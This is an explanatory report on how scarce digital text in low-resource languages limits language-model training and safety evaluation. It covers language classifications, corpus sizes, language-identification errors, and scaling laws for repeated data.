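# Text scarcity in low-resource languages and its limits on AI safety evaluation and training

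## What makes a language low-resource for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from written examples to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. The amount of text available to learn from varies enormously between languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages today, but Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) estimate in *BYOL* that fewer than 100 have enough digital text to meaningfully influence the training of modern models. About 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use widely, is in twenty languages. Languages with little digital text are called "low-resource".

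### How a model learns, and how developers make it safe

Before a model can process text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A common English word is usually one token, while a long or rare word is several. Low-resource languages, and languages that build long words out of many parts, tend to need more tokens than English for the same content. Schlaepfer (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, writes that companies usually charge by the token, so speakers of these languages pay more and wait longer. These differences also make text supplies harder to compare, because a million tokens in one language may hold less content than a million in another.

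Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a very large body of text and predicts each token from the tokens before it. Loss is the average error in these predictions. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes in position $i$, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

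Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute a prediction from the preceding tokens. Large models have billions of parameters. A model with more parameters can capture finer patterns, provided there is enough text to train on. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a large multilingual collection of web text, lists larger models and more pretraining text among the main reasons models have improved.

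A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore add safety training, which uses examples to teach the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. An example might pair a request with a good answer, or with two answers and a person's judgment of which is better. Crude safety training can cause over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

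Safety evaluation measures how well safety training worked. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests, and a person or a program judges each answer. The testers then report the unsafe-answer rate, which is the share of requests that drew harmful content. A careful evaluation also includes harmless requests, to catch over-refusal. In a language other than English, testers need requests written in that language and a judge that can understand the answers.

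### Counting text instead of speakers

For a language model, a low-resource language is one with little digital text usable for training. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text there is. Zamir and colleagues compared the two for more than 1,000 written languages and found that Icelandic, with a small population, has a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki and Kituba, each with millions of speakers, have very little. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) similarly compares two official languages. Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had about 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles.

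The amount of research on a language does not closely follow its number of speakers either. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) counts 204 papers on Amharic, which has 57 million speakers, and 140 on Swahili, which has 150 million. The survey attributes the difference to institutional support, available data and language policy.

How little text counts as little is a matter of convention. Zamir and colleagues draw their lines by the number of words in the FineWeb2 collection:

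- Extreme-low-resource: up to 5 million words.
- Low-resource: 5 million to 2 billion words.
- Mid-resource: 2 billion to 100 billion words.
- High-resource: more than 100 billion words.

They call the boundaries indicative and add that the work needed to build a good model also depends on the language's writing system and its similarity to languages with more data.

Many researchers use "low-resource" to mean different things, so two papers on low-resource languages may be about different shortages. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers on such languages and found no agreed definition. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, meaning text to which people have attached answers or categories. It made up 39.8% of the cases in which papers used a criterion based on data, while a lack of online data made up 6.9% and a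 lack of digitized text 1.7%.

### The six classes of Joshi and colleagues

The best-known classification, by Joshi and colleagues, sorts 2,485 languages by how much unlabelled text and labelled data each has. It estimates unlabelled text from the number of Wikipedia pages in the language, and labelled data from the number of datasets listed in two catalogues of language resources, one American (LDC) and one European (ELRA).

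| Class | Name | What the languages have | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually no text or labelled data | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
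| 4 | The Underdogs | Text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | Large amounts of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Researchers still use these classes to sort their results. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of search across languages, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. Under this rule, a result for low-resource languages does not cover Bengali, which is in class 3, although other work treats it as underserved.

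A language's class depends on which catalogues one consults. LDC and ELRA both charge fees, which excludes researchers who can't pay them. When Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, added the datasets on Hugging Face, a free public repository, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh rose from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from 1 to 4. The scheme also counts each dataset as one unit regardless of size. Joshi and colleagues did this because a translation system needs millions of examples and a question-answering system about 100,000, so raw totals would mislead. But the classes therefore measure the effort spent on a language and don't show how many tokens a developer could train on.

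Wikipedia is also a doubtful proxy for the amount of text in a language. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the size of a language's Wikipedia often misrepresents its supply of unlabelled text, and proposes sorting languages by their share of Common Crawl instead. But Common Crawl covered fewer languages when Ranathunga and de Silva collected their data in 2021. It identified only 160, about half as many as had a Wikipedia. Zamir and colleagues also note that the existing classification predates the current generation of language models, and that the web text available in many languages has changed a great deal since.

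Counting data misses other differences between languages. Gujarati and Gorontalo are both in class 1, but Gujarati has 56 million native speakers, Google Translate support and, by Ranathunga and de Silva's count, 189 papers in the field's main archive. Gorontalo has 1 million speakers, no Google Translate support and no papers. Nigatu and colleagues compare two other class 1 languages, Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers, state funding and a place in the schools. Collecting more text makes sense for Kalaallisut, but Nigatu and colleagues argue that Cherokee needs new speakers more than it needs text.

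### Three shortages

For AI safety the single label "low-resource" hides three separate shortages, each with its own unit.

The largest shortage by volume is of pretraining text, which researchers count in tokens or words. A widely spoken language outside the top group may have billions of tokens. *Structural Silence* (2026) puts Bengali at about 30 billion tokens in one of the largest collections for Indian languages, against about 2 trillion for English in a large open collection, a ratio of 67 to 1. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different projects. Many smaller languages have only millions of words.

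Safety training data is best counted in thousands of examples. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), shows how widely the sets vary in size. Developers trained one guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, on only 1,000 examples. Another used 386,000 examples across nine languages, or about 43,000 per language if evenly spread. Even at 500 tokens per example, 43,000 examples come to about 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the Bengali text above. The examples are hard to produce because someone has to write or translate each request, decide what a good answer would be, and check that the translation kept the harmful meaning.

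Evaluation needs test sets and people qualified to judge the answers. Test sets, like training sets, run to thousands of items. XSafety, an early multilingual safety test, has 28,000 items across ten languages, or about 2,800 in each. Judging the answers takes tens of people at most. As a rough illustration, if three people judge each of 2,800 answers and each person judges 200 a day, the work takes 42 person-days, so ten people could finish in about a week. Several dialects, or questions that call for a doctor or a lawyer, would require more people, though hardly thousands.

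Ten qualified judges can be hard to find, because each has to read the language well, know the place where people speak it, and understand the rules that separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, in which a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A judge who did not know the products could easily have passed those answers. Software can do some of the judging, but only if it handles the language well, and training it to do so requires text that is scarce.

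A language can have one of these shortages without having another. Persian accounted for about 0.7% of the pages in a July 2026 release of Common Crawl, slightly more than Arabic, but *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) describes its annotations, the labels attached to text, as scarce. Saraiki has little text but millions of speakers who could judge a model's answers, while Icelandic has plenty of text for its size but few speakers to recruit. Money spent on one shortage may do little for the others. For example, buying a billion more tokens of web text would not provide judgments of whether a model's answers were safe.

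### Three views of the limit

People who study the problem disagree about how much of it comes down to text.

One view is that the main limit is a shortage of text. Zamir and colleagues write that a lack of large, clean bodies of text limits how well models handle many languages, and that it is currently infeasible to build a language into a model with less than about 5 million words. For such languages, they recommend translating each request into English and the answer back. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler argues more generally that models will be less powerful and less useful where data are missing, even for languages with hundreds of millions of speakers. Both sources are mainly about what models can do. Applied to safety, their view implies that a model cannot reliably decline a request it barely understands.

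A more hopeful view is that transfer from large languages removes most of the shortage. In cross-lingual transfer, training a model on one language improves its performance in another. Joshi and colleagues (2020) described the hope that a model trained on many languages at once would need labelled data in only some of them, citing 2019 work by Devlin and colleagues, Artetxe and Schwenk, and others. The model would still need large amounts of plain text in every language, and Joshi and colleagues warned that the method would widen the gap for class 0 languages, which have almost none. Bu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to safety. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the method trains a model to represent the same request similarly across languages, so that a single update spreads safe behaviour to many languages without example answers in the target languages.

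Schlaepfer argues that low-resource languages are as suited to language models as any others, and that the limit is money and institutions. In his account, developers compete over a narrow set of models built for a few dominant languages, and market forces have not brought in the investment the others need. He therefore addresses his proposals to governments, which could make public contracts, or access to national archives and broadcasters' material, conditional on better performance and safety in local languages. Nigatu and colleagues trace the shortage further back, to politics and history. Kenya kept English as the language of formal business after independence and made Swahili the national language, so most of its digital text is in those two. Its 2010 constitution gave more weight to the country's other languages, but the money to act on this did not follow.

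## How much usable text does each language have?

Most estimates of how much text a language has start from web crawls, in which software follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports a crawl of 2.1 billion pages, or about 400 terabytes uncompressed. By the World Bank's count, English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* reports that 122 language codes each had under 0.1% of the pages in a later 2026 crawl. That page appears to be an automated compilation, so its figure is only a rough guide.

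### The open collections

Developers rarely train on a raw crawl. They start from a collection that someone has sorted by language and cleaned. Three large ones are open to anyone:

- MADLAD-400, which Google released in 2023, has about 2.7 trillion tokens outside English.
- FineWeb2, from the company Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, leaves out English and covers 1,868 language-script pairs, each being one language in one writing system. Its text comes from 96 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2013 and April 2024.
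- HPLT 3.0, from a European academic consortium, covers almost 200 language-script pairs. It has about 16 trillion tokens of English and 13 trillion of everything else, drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens for a sample of languages in MADLAD-400, FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0, using Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer for all three. Ukrainian has 31 billion tokens in MADLAD-400, 49 billion in FineWeb2 and 81 billion in HPLT 3.0. Basque has 1.5 billion in each of the first two and 3.2 billion in HPLT 3.0. Adding these figures would count many pages twice, because FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 both draw on Common Crawl.

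Counts for smaller languages come from FineWeb2 and the previous HPLT release, version 2.0, which *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes. Tokens in HPLT 2.0 are close to whole words, at about five characters each in Māori.

| Language | Amount | Unit | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion | Gemma 3 tokens | Oepen and colleagues, November 2025 |
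| Spanish | 658 billion | Gemma 3 tokens | Oepen and colleagues, November 2025 |
| Ukrainian | 81 billion | Gemma 3 tokens | Oepen and colleagues, November 2025 |
| Galician | 3.1 billion | Gemma 3 tokens | Oepen and colleagues, November 2025 |
| Bengali | 6.2 billion | words | *FineWeb2*, June 2025 |
| Swahili | 570 million | words | *FineWeb2*, June 2025 |
| Amharic | 240 million | words | *FineWeb2*, June 2025 |
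| Māori | 87 million | word-like tokens | *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset*, March 2025 |
| Northern Sotho | 5.3 million | word-like tokens | *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset*, March 2025 |

In HPLT 3.0, English has about 200 times as much text as Ukrainian and about 5,000 times as much as Galician. These ratios are somewhat too high. For most languages, Oepen and colleagues removed near-identical pages across the whole dataset, but for English, Russian and Chinese they did so only within each crawl, to save computation. A page that appears in several crawls can therefore count several times in the English total.

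Most languages in FineWeb2 have far less text than any language in the table. Only 203 of its 1,868 language-script pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer.

A larger collection is not always better. Oepen and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on 100 billion tokens from each collection and tested them in seven languages. The models trained on MADLAD-400, the oldest and smallest collection, scored highest, followed by those trained on HPLT 3.0. They offer no explanation for this result and call for follow-up studies.

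### Bytes, words and tokens

The table mixes units because its sources do, and none of the units measures content equally well in every language. Bytes are the simplest to count, but UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two or more for each character of a non-Latin script. In some scripts, such as Chinese, each character carries enough meaning to offset the extra bytes, but this isn't true of many others.

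Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured the net effect on texts that exist in more than one language. They define the byte premium of a language, relative to English, as

$$\mathrm{BP} = \frac{\text{bytes needed in the language}}{\text{bytes needed for the same content in English}}$$

and calculated it for 1,155 languages. Swahili, in Latin letters, has a premium of 1.07. The premium is 1.82 for Russian, 2.37 for Hindi, 4.34 for Georgian and 5.10 for Burmese. A gigabyte of Georgian thus holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

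Dividing a collection's size by the premium gives its size in English-equivalent bytes. FineWeb2 has 12.35 gigabytes of Burmese and 3.08 gigabytes of Swahili, so Burmese appears to have four times as much text. After conversion:

$$\text{Burmese: } \frac{12.35}{5.10} \approx 2.4 \text{ GB} \qquad \text{Swahili: } \frac{3.08}{1.07} \approx 2.9 \text{ GB}$$

Swahili turns out to have slightly more.

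The premiums are estimates, and some look doubtful. Irish has a premium of 1.97 and Scottish Gaelic 0.99, although the two languages are closely related and share an alphabet. Badly matched translations in the underlying data are a more likely cause than a real difference between the languages. Arnett and colleagues also found that adjusted sizes predicted a model's test scores better than raw sizes did, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

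Counting words avoids the problem with counting bytes but requires a way to find where words end. Burmese does not always put spaces between words. In HPLT 2.0, the average Burmese token is almost 13 characters long, so the corpus's 453 million Burmese tokens represent much more text than the same number of Māori tokens would.

Token counts depend on the tokenizer as well as the text. *FineWeb2* compares nine tokenizers on Wikipedia articles. The count for English hardly varies, at 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per word. A Telugu word takes 2.1 tokens on average with the tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual model, and 10.1 with that of Meta's Llama 3. At those rates, FineWeb2's 891 million words of Telugu come to 1.9 billion or 9 billion tokens.

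### From raw crawl to filtered text

Every figure in the table is the amount of text left after a series of filters. *FineWeb2* tested its filters on nine languages, including Swahili, whose text went through four steps.

1. Text extraction. Software pulls the readable text out of each web page and drops the code, menus and other surroundings. Common Crawl runs an extraction of its own, which gives a sense of the scale: across all languages, its February 2026 crawl takes up 79.5 tebibytes as compressed pages and 6.0 as compressed text.
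2. Language identification. The developers first set aside the English pages, about 40% of all documents. A program called GlotLID then labelled each remaining page with a language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The cut-off varied by language, and for Swahili it was 0.3, which removed 64.2% of the text labelled as Swahili.
3. Deduplication. Another program grouped near-identical documents and kept one from each group.
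4. Quality filters. Three sets of rules removed documents with signs of poor text, such as many repeated lines, few lines ending in punctuation, or words of unusual length. Averaged over the nine test languages, the sets removed about 40%, 47% and 26% of the text when the developers applied each alone. Many documents break more than one rule, so the combined loss is smaller than the sum.

What remained was 1.2 million documents containing 570 million words.

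Much of the text that the second step removed was not useful for training. The developers trained a small model on Swahili text at each of several cut-offs and tested it on a scale where guessing scores zero. The model scored 8.8% with no cut-off, 10.9% at the cut-off they chose, and 11.6% at a stricter one that removed 70% of the text.

According to the catalogue entry *HPLT – Faroese*, cleaning the deduplicated Faroese text removed 69% of documents, reducing them from 773,000 to 240,000, but only 44% of words, reducing them from 166 million to 93 million. The removed lines averaged about five words, a length typical of menus, headings and links, while the remaining lines averaged 21. Counting before cleaning would have overestimated the supply of Faroese text by a factor of three in documents and 1.8 in words.

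### Pages in the wrong language

Language identification fails most often where text is scarcest. Let $x$ be the share of all web pages that are really in a language, $r$ the share of those pages that the program recognises, and $f$ the share of all other pages that it wrongly assigns to the language. The share of its finds that are correct, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{x\,r}{x\,r + (1-x)\,f}$$

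Suppose that one page in 10,000 is in the language, and that the program recognises 95% of those pages and mislabels 0.1% of the rest. In a crawl of 10 million pages, it would find 950 of the 1,000 real ones and add about 10,000 wrong ones, so under 9% of the pages it collected would be in the language. The same error rates would hardly matter for English, because English makes up a much larger share of the crawl.

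FineWeb2's language identification labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers and little presence on the web. Most of the text was in English and German. A filter that keeps only documents containing common words of the language should have removed it, but the developers had taken their list of common Dagbani words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where many articles are untranslated copies from English. After they cleaned the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the text.

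The developers then added a stricter filter for languages with little text, which looks for words that are common in one language and rare in all others. Native speakers checked it by reading 2,000 random documents for each of three languages. The share of documents actually in the language rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, from 2% to 27% for Gilaki (a language of northern Iran), and from 1.8% to 4.1% for Moroccan Arabic. FineWeb2 lists 844 million words as Moroccan Arabic. If the 4.1% share holds for the whole Moroccan Arabic set and the mislabelled documents are about as long as the correct ones, about 35 million of those words are Moroccan Arabic.

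FineWeb2 also lists 506 million words of Middle High German, which people stopped writing around 1500. That count is more than twice the one for Amharic and is hard to believe. Zamir and colleagues use FineWeb2's word counts to sort languages into groups, so errors like these can put a language in the wrong group.

HPLT 3.0 has a similar problem with closely related languages. Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers inspect random documents in 23 languages. For most languages, at most a few percent of the documents were in the wrong language. But 66% to 75% of the documents labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian, and 19% to 31% of those labeled Asturian were in another language, often Spanish. The error rate for Yoruba, the only African language in the audit, was fairly low, at 4% to 11%.

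Better tests may help developers find such errors earlier. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) provides one, built with help from language communities, for language identification on real web pages. It covers 109 languages, a small fraction of those listed in FineWeb2.

### Copies, scripture and machine translation

Even text in the right language may add little if it repeats other text. In HPLT 2.0, on average, 52% of the segments (roughly, lines) in a language were unique. This rose to 73% in HPLT 3.0, which removed duplicates across crawls for most languages, and the gain was generally larger for small and medium-sized languages. In HPLT 2.0, more than 20 languages had at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia, partly because each crawl had collected the same articles again, compared with only seven languages in HPLT 3.0.

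Much of the text available in low-resource languages is religious. In 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, more than half the documents come from Bible websites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects, with the Bible accounting for most. In HPLT 3.0, which leaves out most of the smallest languages, up to 25 languages, many of them African, still get more than half their documents from biblical sites. A model trained on such a corpus would have little text about medicines, loans or elections to learn from.

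Some of this imbalance may come from how the text was identified. For many languages, the Bible was the only clean text available for training the language identifier, so it may recognise biblical language more readily than a football report or an online argument. If so, the web has more everyday text in these languages than the collections suggest, though nobody can tell from the collections how much more.

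Machine-translated pages are harder to count. The HPLT speakers had one category, "unnatural" text, for very obvious machine translation, lists of search keywords and boilerplate. They put between 24% and 30% of Czech documents in it, but at most 5% of Yoruba ones. These figures don't measure the amount of machine translation, because the category includes other kinds of text and speakers would miss good translations. The speakers also disagreed widely, with one Czech reader marking 34% of documents as unnatural and another only 1%. Apart from the translations that crawls pick up by accident, developers also translate text on purpose to enlarge a collection.

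### When the text runs out

Developers of the largest models are approaching the limit of public text even in English. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with an estimate of all public text written by people. In a 2024 revision, they projected that the largest training sets will match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continues, or slightly earlier if developers "overtrain" their models by using more text than is most efficient for a model's size. In the first version, they expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

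Villalobos and colleagues project one date range for when the total stock of text will run out, rather than separate dates for each language. Since English makes up so much of the web, the range mainly reflects English and a few other large languages. It is of little use for languages such as Galician and Swahili, whose text has, for practical purposes, already run out.

Large models now typically train on trillions of tokens. A run that used 5 trillion tokens of English would take less than a third of the English in HPLT 3.0, so a developer could make the next run three times as large without repeating any text. HPLT 3.0 has only 3.1 billion tokens of Galician, and a run that used them all would leave no new Galician text in the dataset for the next one.

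Even modest experiments can need more text than small languages have. Oepen and colleagues planned to train their test models on 100 billion tokens in each of nine European languages, but only Czech, French and Spanish had that much in HPLT 3.0. They repeated the text for the other languages, making more than 30 passes through it for Basque and Galician. The FineWeb2 experiments ran into the same problem at 30 billion tokens. Of the four earlier collections used for comparison, only two had enough Hindi to avoid excessive repetition, and all four had limited Telugu and Swahili. How much a model gains from repeated text depends on the model's size and the number of repetitions, as discussed in the next section.

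New web pages add little text in small languages. Common Crawl's February 2026 crawl included 626 million addresses that earlier crawls had not visited. A language with 0.1% of them would gain 626,000 pages before filtering. If filters kept a third of those pages, at about 470 words each, as in FineWeb2's Swahili data, the language would gain about 100 million words. Most languages have far less than 0.1% of the web.

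## How large a model can a small body of text support?

A developer who trains a model from scratch using only text in one low-resource language has to choose the model's size. If the model is too small, it will miss patterns in the text, and if it is too large, the extra parameters will use more computation but add little. Researchers estimate the right size with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the losses of many trained models and then use to predict the loss of a new one.

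### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it is trained on. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no model can fully predict the next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The third is the loss added by limited text, and it shrinks as $D$ grows. The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed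 Gopher, which used about as much computation but had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the training text.

Computation, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations in training. It is roughly $6ND$, or six operations per parameter per token, which covers making each prediction and working out how to correct it. With $C$ fixed, a larger model must read fewer tokens. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ into the law leaves only $N$ to choose:

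$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

The second term falls as $N$ grows and the third rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens would. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

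*M³ Scaling Law* (Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada, 2026) uses $D^*(C)$ for $D_{\text{opt}}$, the compute-optimal corpus size, which is the amount of text that a developer with compute budget $C$ would ideally have. If a language has less text than $D^*(C)$, text is the tighter constraint, and if it has more, computation is.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so the best model size and the best amount of text grow at about the same rate. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the law to results on C4, a collection of English web text, and obtained $A = 521$, $B = 1488$, $E = 1.87$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.353$. The ratio of tokens to parameters is then

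$$\frac{D_{\text{opt}}}{N_{\text{opt}}} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha} = \left(\frac{1488}{521}\right)^{1/0.353} \approx 20$$

Chinchilla has the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so dividing a language's token count by 20 gives the model size that matches one pass through its text. The table also shows the size for four passes, counting repeated tokens as new.

| Unique tokens | Model size, one pass | Operations | Model size, four passes | Operations |
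|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 billion | 50 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 200 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 3.1 billion (Galician in HPLT 3.0) | 155 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 620 million | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only approximate. Muennighoff and colleagues report that, for Gopher's computing budget, the best model has 40 billion or 73 billion parameters depending on the dataset and the fitting method, which implies about 60 or 18 tokens per parameter. At 60 tokens per parameter, a language with 100 million tokens would match a model of only 1.7 million parameters. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, several groups have confirmed that model size and text should grow together, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

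A compute-optimal model is the best one for a given amount of computation, but the same text can produce a better model if more computation is available. Compute-optimal training on a small language's text takes very little. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second could train the 50-million-parameter model in the table in under an hour. A developer with more computation can train a larger model, train on the text several times, or both.

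### What repeated text is worth

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. To find out what happens when the text repeats, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models for up to 1,500 epochs, or full passes through the text. They assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, since the model has already learned part of what the text contains. If a token loses a share $\delta$ of its value each time, then $U$ unique tokens repeated $R$ times after the first pass are worth

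$$D' = U + (1-\delta)U + (1-\delta)^2U + \dots + (1-\delta)^{R}U$$

new tokens. They approximate this sum by

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

where $R^*$ is a constant that they estimated at 15.4. For four epochs, $R$ is 3, and

$$\frac{D'}{U} = 1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right) \approx 3.7$$

| Epochs | Worth, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
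| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

The first few repetitions are almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens. Later repetitions add much less. Going from 16 epochs to 40 takes two and a half times the computation but adds only about 40% to the effective amount of text. By this formula, the 100 billion tokens of repeated Galician text that Oepen and colleagues used had about the same effect as 45 billion new ones.

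As an example, take a budget of $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. With 20 tokens per parameter, $C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$, so

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{1.2 \times 10^{19}}{120}} \approx 316 \text{ million} \qquad D^*(C) = 20N \approx 6.3 \text{ billion}$$

A language with 1.6 billion tokens would need about four epochs to supply 6.3 billion. The repeated text would be about as useful as 5.9 billion new tokens, so the developer would lose little from the shortage. A language with 160 million tokens would need 40 epochs, and its repeated text would be only as useful as 2.4 billion new tokens. Akimoto and colleagues derive the same rule, that the best number of epochs is about $D^*(C)$ divided by the available text, and it holds as long as that number is small.

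Muennighoff and colleagues treat model size in the same way. Parameters beyond the size that matches one pass lose value faster than repeated text does, with a constant of 5.3 rather than 15.4. The researchers conclude that extra computation should go mostly into more epochs rather than larger models. Together, the two constants also set a minimum loss. With 100 million unique tokens, the formula gives a loss of 6.4 for the matched model after one pass and about 3.9 for unlimited parameters and epochs. A matched model would also reach about 3.9 after a single pass through 1 billion new tokens. So on these figures, even unlimited computation on 100 million tokens would do no better than one pass through ten times as much text with a matched model.

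They trained 93 models on the same 100 million tokens, roughly what Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian had in an older web collection after filtering. The best size was somewhere between 140 million and 420 million parameters, or 20 to 60 times the matched number, which they put at about 7 million. Repetition and extra size cut the loss by more than half, beyond the 39% cut that would reach the formula's floor of 3.9.

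### Testing the laws on small languages

That mismatch is unsurprising, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law mainly to much larger models. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, and the smallest had 14 times as many as the 5-million-parameter model in the first table. Their formula also fitted runs below 10²¹ operations less well than larger runs, and every budget in that table is below 10²¹ operations.

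Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, traced a further problem to the constants Muennighoff and colleagues used. Those constants came from Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs, which used different software and text preparation, and they explained only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted directly to the single-epoch runs explained 99%. With the new constants, the 5.3 for extra parameters became about 3,300, so extra parameters hardly lose value. This removes the main reason for preferring more epochs to larger models. The 15.4 for repeated text came from the same fit as the 5.3, so it should also be treated as a rough estimate.

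Lovelace and colleagues then trained hundreds of models of their own at a scale closer to that of small languages, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. They found that too many epochs make the loss rise. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting text it has not seen. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues cannot represent it, because in that formula repetition can become worthless but never harmful. The simplest version of the new law adds a penalty:

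$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P \, R \, \frac{N}{U}$$

The third term counts repeated tokens in full, and the last term is a penalty that reduces their benefit. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and the size of the model, and shrinks with more unique text. In the most detailed version, each extra repetition adds a larger penalty than the one before.

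To compare the three laws, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each predicted would be best. They measured perplexity, which is $e^L$, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Unique tokens | Operations | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
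| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

The larger models trained for fewer epochs performed better each time. With 500 million tokens, the models chosen by the two older laws got worse when the computation was doubled. The better model for 250 million tokens had 56 times as many parameters as the 20-to-1 rule gives for a single pass.

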